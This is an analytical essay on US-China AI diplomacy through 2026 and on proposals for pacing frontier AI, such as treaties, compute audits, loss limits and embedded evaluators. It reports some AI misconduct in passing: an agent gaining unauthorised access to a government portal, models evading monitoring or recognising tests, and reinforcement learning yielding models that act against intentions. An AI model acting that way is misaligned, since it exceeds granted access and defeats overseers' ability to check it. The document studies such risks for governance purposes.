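The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand the risks. The declaration did not create an agency or impose duties on developers.

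American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their industry. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed before President Biden left office. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country also backed the other's non-binding resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly that year.

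The United States and China diverged in 2025 over the role of international bodies. In February, China signed a statement on inclusive AI at the Paris summit, and the United States refused to. In July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and technical standards and help developing countries get access to AI. Two months later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

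China's support for an international organisation does not imply support for an inspection agency. Li proposed coordination and shared benefits, which fit a standards agency like the one Erdélyi and Goldsmith described, but he did not offer to let foreigners count chips in Chinese data centres. The United States rejected a global regulator but did not reject direct talks with China, and those talks followed.

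AI was one of many subjects when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Fudan University (2026), the visit put AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, and the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. The introduction to DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels "uncertain".

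### The September 2026 summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington in the last week of September. Negotiators had discussed AI at trade consultations shortly before. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

Trump sounded unlikely to accept new rules. Early on 24 September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. Despite Trump's claim that China shared his position, Xi urged safeguards at the White House that day while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

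They nevertheless agreed on a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) described both, and China's State Council released a nearly identical passage the next day. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reported both.

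The two governments' texts of the three-sentence agreement differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026". The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text still used the term AI. These differences hardly matter for a conversation, but an agency's treaty would need one definition of what it covered.

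The channel is the more substantial of the two results because it could move the two countries from talking to reporting incidents. But nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which events would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, officials had still not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

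The definition of a reportable incident would determine what each country has to disclose. ChinaTechNews reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. China had no direct part in the incident, so Washington would have no reason to report it if the channel covers only threats to the other country. But if the channel covers any serious loss of control, Washington would have to report it, and might have to describe an American company's unreleased model to China, its main competitor.

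Chinese commentary after the summit favoured fairly strict rules. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, interviewed people close to the talks for 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It listed three tasks for the November exchange:

- agree on how to classify risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control
- settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report
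- bring AI into the wider relationship and let more countries be heard

The second task goes well beyond the published agreement because it includes consequences for staying silent. The article also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could build trust and a framework first if the federal government was slow. California regulates frontier developers, but the US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, so this route allows at most exchanges of information.

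A communication channel also helps only if both governments are willing to use it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, rightly emphasise that officials who already speak regularly are more likely to answer a call. The September agreement also included faster work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

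Trump has said that he does not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). This doesn't strictly contradict the agreement, since two governments can warn each other of accidents without governing anything together. But it is fairly direct evidence against the dialogue growing into an agency while he is president.

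### What came of the exchange due in November

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the US-China AI dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

The American side was more forthcoming. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a small step towards common tests, because two laboratories can compare methods for years without accepting each other's results.

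Xi and Trump met on 19 November and discussed AI. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The account also says Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but the account mentions no mechanism for AI.

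Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the regional summit the same day, he acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, but opposed global regulation that could control or stifle it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call in July for shared governance rules and technical standards.

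The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments confirmed this, it would limit the use of AI but not its development. But the Chinese account of the meeting contains only Xi's general statement about human control. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

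It is therefore unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The governments may count the leaders' own conversation about AI in November as that exchange. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month, and neither government seems to have published an account of a separate meeting of officials by early December. The published record contains no agreed definition of an incident, no shared test and no date for another session.

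In terms of the five grades, the two governments are talking and have agreed in principle to report incidents. They may also be comparing test methods, but neither has offered to admit inspectors or limit training. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, thinks the natural next step is to address what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He also thinks an idea that has become US policy is an obstacle to this.

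Optimists can fairly reply that this is quick progress. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. At the start of that year, the two countries had no incident channel and no regular dialogue on AI. Yuyuan Tantian's contacts thought cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months earlier. Three years of slow diplomacy also can't refute the premise that both countries will join *eventually*, but without a date that premise is of little use to an agency. Strong open-weight models are a few months behind the leaders, so a treaty that both countries join in 2040 would do nothing about a capability that appears in 2028.

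The two governments would probably also want different limits. A fixed ceiling on capability would hold American companies in place until Chinese ones caught up, while a rule that slowed everyone in proportion would preserve the American lead. Xi has less to lose than Trump from calling for joint safeguards, because American companies would reach a ceiling first. He may still be sincere, but his statements are weaker evidence that China would consent than they would be if China were ahead.

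### Chips as a penalty and as a reward

Several proposals offer access to advanced chips as a more practical reason to join. Chips give an agency influence over China only if other countries can withhold them. But withholding them gives China a reason to distrust the countries that do so, and to build its own supply, which will eventually make the threat useless.

The United States has restricted China's access to chips since 2022, so China has already borne much of the penalty that an agency would impose for staying out, and threatening that penalty would now have less effect. An agency could still offer relief from the restrictions, but only if the United States is willing to lift them in return for safeguards. Bessent's remarks suggest it is not. He told CNBC in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so in his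 view the restrictions already serve safety without any agreement.

That month the United States tightened its chip controls while holding talks with China. On 16 November it announced its rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met. Five days later Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, Caixin reports. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the détente, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes left open. The meeting still went ahead, and both leaders spoke warmly of it. Tighter controls evidently don't prevent talks, but an agency would need more than talks.

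It is also uncertain how much China's government wants the reward. Bessent said that China could buy nothing better than the H200 and had ordered few of them, as it tried to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. Companies such as Moonshot clearly want American chips, but the government would decide whether to join, and it may prefer to let them go without enough chips for a while to free itself from foreign suppliers. A better chip than the H200 would be more tempting, so an agency would learn little about what would persuade China to join from its reaction to an ageing one.

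Belfield proposes turning the restrictions into a bargain. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a state that accepted safeguards would get access to chips, much as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty get help with civilian nuclear power. This would correct a fault in the present controls, which China has no reliable way to end. The treaty also offers an encouraging precedent, because China joined it in 1992 after denouncing it for years as a device for keeping the superpowers' monopoly. However, China joined 24 years after the treaty opened for signature, and it kept its weapons as a recognised nuclear power.

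The United States may be reluctant to join because safeguards against dangerous training would not stop China from overtaking it. The same chips can train a safe model that designs better weapons or wins export markets. A US government that cares mainly about its lead would be giving up that lead in return for inspections. China might not trust the arrangement, since a later US president could find it in breach for political reasons and cut off supplies after Chinese companies had come to depend on them. Belfield would also start with US allies and leave adversaries until last, so China would first encounter the agency as its target. It would then have some reason to see the agency as the existing export controls under an international name.

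In his September essay, which sets out four levels of global agreement, Amodei calls for cooperating with China on safety while keeping the export controls. He argues that Chinese companies could otherwise pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk," as ABC News quotes him. On this view, an American lead makes restraint possible, because a company that is well ahead can slow down without losing its place. The lead may also give the United States something to bargain with.

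The usual objection to Amodei's proposal is that China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States held it back, which is close to how Chinese media described the proposal. Cold War history gives the proposal some support, because the superpowers negotiated SALT I and the 1987 missile treaty while CoCom, a committee of Western governments, kept advanced computers and other technology from the Soviet bloc. But the Soviet Union had rough parity in nuclear weapons by then, whereas a freeze on AI would leave China behind because it has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

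Export controls would cause a more awkward problem once inspection began. An agency like the IAEA would start by requiring each member to declare all its advanced chips and their locations. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers brought in about a third of China's computing power. China would have to either admit to having smuggled chips, which would help US investigators trace the sellers, or leave them out and be in breach from the first day. Belfield's bargain could include an amnesty for chips already in the country. Amodei's approach makes an amnesty harder, because the controls would still be in force and the declaration would show the United States where to tighten them.

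The two premises conflict mildly at the lower grades and severely at the higher ones. Neither country has to reveal its chips to report an accident, and the September agreement survived a new round of controls within two months. Inspections and limits would require both countries to reveal their chips. A designer who wants both countries in an inspection agency probably has to decide whether keeping China behind matters more than letting inspectors in, and the United States has so far chosen to keep China behind.

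### Countries and developers outside the deal

If the two governments overcame these obstacles and agreed on common tests, inspectors and limits, they could achieve more than any other pair of countries, because their agreement would cover every developer now at the frontier and nearly all the strongest open-weight models. If both required staged release, dangerous capabilities could take longer to become free to download anywhere in the world.

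An agreement between only the United States and China would still leave out a good deal of AI development. The two countries have received about 82% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. If other countries held the remaining 18% of the stock at the end of 2025, they had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s, enough for more than 130 training runs of 10^26 operations at once. France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Aramco have already trained models above 10^25 operations. A strict agreement would also give researchers and investors a reason to move to a country that had not signed it, particularly if that country already had data centres full of American chips.

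The United States and China could press other countries to join, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. The two superpowers wrote much of the treaty together and then urged their allies to sign. Most countries did, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea joined and later left. Four exceptions in half a century is a respectable record for a technology that needs reactors or enrichment plants, but it would be a poor record for AI models if a dozen companies could train them or anyone could copy them after a single release.

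Other countries might also resent a rule that two governments had written for them. Gomez objected to standards from a few American companies, and a joint American and Chinese standard would give Canada no more say than theirs. Yuyuan Tantian recognises this in its third task, more voices at the table, and China appeals to the same feeling among developing countries with its proposed organisation. But a wider negotiation would probably take longer, and it would have to include Russia, which can veto any UN Security Council response to a violation.

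Even the incident channel leaves out other countries. If an American model broke into another Australian portal, the September agreement would at most require the United States to tell China, not Australia.

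## Later designs and the premises they change

Most of the plans examined so far date from before January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. People who designed treaties and agencies after that knew that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date and that strong models can become free to download within months. Some responded with much tighter limits on chips, while others looked for ways to supervise what happens inside the leading companies.

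### A treaty that postpones the hardest decision

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviewed earlier proposals and suggested a conditional AI safety treaty. Countries would agree on a compute threshold, and developers training above it would have to accept audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

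A treaty that requires governments to stop only if strong evidence of danger appears is easier to sign. A government that doubts the danger gives up little by signing, because it doesn't expect such evidence. The United States and China would both still have to join, but they would not have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is.

The signatories would have to agree once the institutes called for a pause. A particular company would then have to halt a very expensive project, and its government would have a reason to dispute the test results. The treaty therefore works only if tests reveal danger early enough and governments obey institutes they don't control. The international network of institutes that ten members launched in November 2024 did not include China. The treaty also uses a compute threshold to decide whom to audit, so a developer as efficient as DeepSeek might escape auditing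 unless the signatories kept lowering the threshold.

### A worldwide halt with very low thresholds

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a much stricter plan that November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is reason enough to stop. Their agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition. People could keep using existing models.

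The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took four or five times 10^24 operations, so nobody could legally train a similar model from scratch.

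The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. At the rate used earlier for H100s, 16 of them would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could hardly break the ban. But this holds only while training methods stay the same. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, after three years the same 16 chips could produce a model as capable as the banned ones in about 67 days. If it falls sixfold a year, by then they could do it in just over a week, and the run would be too small to need approval.

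For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods. They use the threefold rate and warn that steady gains would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and that nobody could monitor these in an acceptable way. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Someone might also find an entirely different approach to AI that needs few chips.

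Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistle-blowers. Inspectors would make sure that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI text, has more detail on the agency itself. Its International Superintelligence Agency would have a 15-member council that gave the five permanent members of the UN Security Council seats but no veto. The agency's director could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is fast enough to keep up with better training methods, while the IAEA's procedures would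 be too slow. The draft also includes rules for counting operations on chips that use less precise numbers, so a developer could not get under the limit by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

The earlier draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model. DeepSeek used roughly 1.7 × 10^23 to turn V3 into R1, so the limit would have covered that step but not the distillation of R1 into smaller models. Distilling the largest of these took about a hundredth as much compute, too little even to require a report.

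MIRI's plan drops the assumption that there are few frontier developers. It requires governments to find every cluster larger than two standard servers, with a deadline of 120 days in the earlier draft. If 1% of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were in clusters of about 20, there would be about 11,000 such sites. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues estimated that there were about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts. Scher and colleagues would look for the small sites by combining sales records, power use, tips and surprise inspections. They argue that registering only new chips would not be enough, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

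They are unusually open about the plan's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They accept that the political will did not exist in 2025. They say the plan depends on AI continuing to need a lot of compute. They also say it would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but might not if governments waited.

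Waiting has already weakened one of their assumptions. They planned to stop before AI could do much AI research, because after that governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main reason progress had sped up. If AI agents can do the research, interviewing ten thousand people will miss a growing share of it.

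### Evaluators inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, also addresses automated research. The signatories warned that AI research done by AI could improve capabilities faster than people can understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down deliberately. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. IFP, a Washington think tank, later put the number of signatories at over 1,300 and recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification methods.

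AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a chosen capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. The employees' statement sets no such level and creates no inspectorate. It therefore depends on little more than governments being able to build the tools before they have to use them. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

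Amodei suggested one such mechanism in his September essay. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished products and how the company trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once and had begun working with such evaluators by his second essay in November.

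Evaluators of this kind could learn about a model that a company is using internally but has not released. But they can work only where a company lets them in. They would also see far more trade secrets than an inspector who counts chips, so a rival country would be less willing to accept them.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts the comparison with banking, because bank supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can write a critical report but can't make the company act on it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly answers this by asking for legislation. He proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that keeps building better AI), and pacing of the frontier. If Congress passed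 such a law, the evaluators' findings could have legal consequences, at least for American companies.

Under the speed limit described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a developer that trained a model that could advance the frontier would wait for a period before using it to develop stronger AI. The developer could still use its previous model for research in the meantime, so the wait would delay only the extra help the new model provides. That help may be small in one generation and very large in the next.

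### Four levels of global agreement

Amodei's plan also has an international part, with four levels of agreement. At the lowest level, governments would ban narrow dangerous uses of AI, roughly like the understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. At the second, they would share testing methods. At the third, they would adopt a speed limit on AI that improves itself. At the highest level, full pacing, they would jointly control how fast the frontier advances.

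This division makes the premise about the United States and China easier to satisfy, since the two countries can begin with the easier levels and stop when they don't trust each other enough to continue. The incident channel they agreed on in September is a small step of this sort. But the speed limit is much harder than shared testing. The two countries can compare tests without learning much about each other's companies, but to check a speed limit, each would have to know which models the other's companies had finished training and what those models were working on.

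Until China agrees, Amodei's plan depends on how far ahead American companies are. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that companies spend the time making AI safer. But as long as nobody else slows down, American companies can't delay the arrival of a capability by more than their lead. Suppose they are six months ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. In that year the Americans make six months of progress instead of twelve, so they gain six months. If they slow down by only a quarter, the lead lasts two years, but they still gain only six months.

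Scher and colleagues also thought that an American pause would gain about six months. Amodei's year or two is therefore longer than the lead that recent measurements suggest, although unreleased American models may make the true lead somewhat longer. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that stricter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be just enough for the delay Amodei wants. His plan for careful development thus relies on the older premise that governments can withhold chips, and it needs the controls to work considerably better than they have so far.

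Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so if the leaders slowed down or shared less, the followers might slow down too, and the lead would last longer than in the example. How much longer depends on how much of the short lag is due to distillation, which nobody has measured well.

A large and lasting lead might also make an agreement harder to reach. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China to obtain a deal that binds both sides. Like Belfield but unlike Amodei, he treats restrictions as something to bargain with.

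### Limits on pretraining loss

An agreement on pacing also needs a measure of how far the frontier has moved. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss. Under this proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One sufficient advance would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

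*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting more transformative capabilities to appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At a loss of 0.69, the model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, measured as a geometric mean. At 0.88, roughly where OpenAI's models were before the recent acceleration, the probability is 41%. If the loss was still about 0.88 in February 2026 and has since fallen at the rate that Cotra and Denain estimated, it will reach 0.70 in about April 2027, which leaves little time to agree on a limit.

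A loss limit has an advantage over a compute threshold because it doesn't go out of date as training methods improve. A developer who finds a better method will reach the limit with less compute, so an agency would not need to keep estimating how fast algorithmic efficiency was rising. The developer can also track the loss during training and stop before crossing the limit. However, the agency would need developers to measure loss honestly and in the same way.

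Different developers' loss figures don't currently measure the same thing. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.39. A model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a loss of 0.69 per token, although its prediction is no better. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test texts.

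Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's data but raised three objections. The first is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网 explains. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a higher loss may therefore be as capable as one with a lower loss, or more so.

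Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might have trouble with a company that changed its training objective or its way of dividing text into tokens and said it had good technical reasons.

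Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit meant to make AI safer could lead companies to build equally capable models using a riskier method.

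His alternative is to track three things alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures reflect the danger better than operations or loss do. But they mostly become available only after training, and test results are less reliable if the model can tell when it is being tested. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing tests, which is also a problem for the conditional treaty. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants auditors inside the companies to verify the figures, so his scheme depends on the same access as Amodei's.

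### Auditing how companies use their compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) return to counting compute, but they also track what companies use it for. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, what kind of chip it ran on, how long it ran, and which code or data it used. The company would then convert its use of different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, screening for misuse, and research that makes AI more capable. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

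Sorting the jobs is the hard part, because safety research can also make a model more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They would also count customers' conversations that the company later uses for training. To let outsiders check the sorting, the company would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random but weighted toward larger projects. They would start by including the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. They want misreporting to eventually carry legal liability, as it does in financial statements.

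In their example, a company uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities when it is not pacing itself and 20% when it is, a 3.3-fold cut. The world's installed AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the company's own supply grew at that rate, after one year it would be doing as much capabilities work as before the cut. To prevent this, the permitted share would have to keep falling, or the company would have to stop adding chips. Better methods would add to the problem by making each operation achieve more.

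The plan doesn't use a threshold for single training runs, so Kaplan's disclosure about training compute doesn't undermine it. It covers failed experiments, reinforcement learning and the AI agents that do research, which a threshold tends to miss. Dean and Larsen believe that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, that would be excellent for judging whether a company had slowed down but much too imprecise to rule out a secret project. For a company with 700,000 H100s, 6% is 42,000 chips, more than enough for a run of 10^26 operations in three months.

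### Old premises in the new designs

Apart from MIRI's plan, these designs mostly cover companies that have already agreed to cooperate or that one government can compel. Evaluators can be embedded only if a company invites them or a law requires it. Loss limits depend on companies sharing their figures, which OpenAI and Anthropic have done so far. A compute audit starts with a company's own logs, so it covers only the data centres that the company declares. Zhipu could release a dangerous open-weight model while every American company complied with all three measures. A critic can fairly say that these designs still rely on there being only a few developers and visible data centres, but no longer include a defence of that assumption.

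They also rely on the judgement of the companies they cover. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with much of Amodei's plan, including his view that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he considers the safety standards that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". If he is right, even full cooperation among the leading companies would not make their models safe.

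Larsen and colleagues defend partial measures anyway. They judged that a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months, would be helpful if a reasonable third party supervised it. They accept that companies could get around it and that better post-training alone might produce an AI researcher better than any human, but they don't see these gaps as a reason to reject the limit. Companies could start with a rough standard and improve it as people found ways around it.

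Larsen and colleagues worry most about what they call an overhang. While a limit holds, researchers keep discovering better methods that nobody is yet using at full scale. If the limit ends, or a thief passes the methods to a company outside it, capabilities could jump to nearly where they would have been without the limit. They would therefore limit research on algorithms too, which brings them closer to MIRI. They still think a temporary delay is worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time prevents.

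The strength of this defence depends on the danger. Uncontrolled self-improvement would probably begin at a company with the best models and enough chips to run many copies of them as researchers. Very few companies have both, and their data centres are hard to hide. The premise that developers are few is therefore more accurate for this danger than for AI in general, and a regime that covers only the leaders could delay uncontrolled self-improvement for about as long as their lead lasts. Some leaders may act before there is an agreement. Faisal reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about self-improvement.

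The case is much weaker when the danger is AI helping someone make a pathogen, because slowing the leaders postpones the harm only if the followers slow down too. The delay is useful if governments use it to work on vaccines, better screening of DNA orders and other defences, but these designs provide none of those.

| Design | What it changes | Older premises it keeps | New premise it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
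| Conditional treaty, from Scholefield and colleagues | Countries need not agree yet on how great the danger is | A compute threshold selects whom to audit; both powers join | Tests give warning in time, and governments obey an order to pause |
| Worldwide halt, from Scher and colleagues | Developers can be numerous; low limits and research bans hold back efficiency gains | Chips are countable; both powers join | Governments can find small clusters and police research for decades |
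| Employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* | Asks for tools and sets no limits | The US government leads an international effort | The tools are ready before anyone needs them |
| Evaluators and pacing, from Amodei | Access to companies replaces estimates from outside; China can join by stages | Few leading developers; governments can withhold chips | Evaluators' findings have consequences, and the American lead is long enough |
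| Loss limits, from Pachocki | The limit does not loosen as training becomes more efficient | Few leading developers | Loss tracks danger, and companies measure it honestly |
| Wider measures, from Kaplan | Includes gains from reinforcement learning and automated research | Few leading developers | Models reveal their real abilities when tested |
| Compute audits, from Dean and Larsen | The use of compute matters more than the size of any one run | Few leading developers with declared data centres | Auditors can tell capabilities research from other work |
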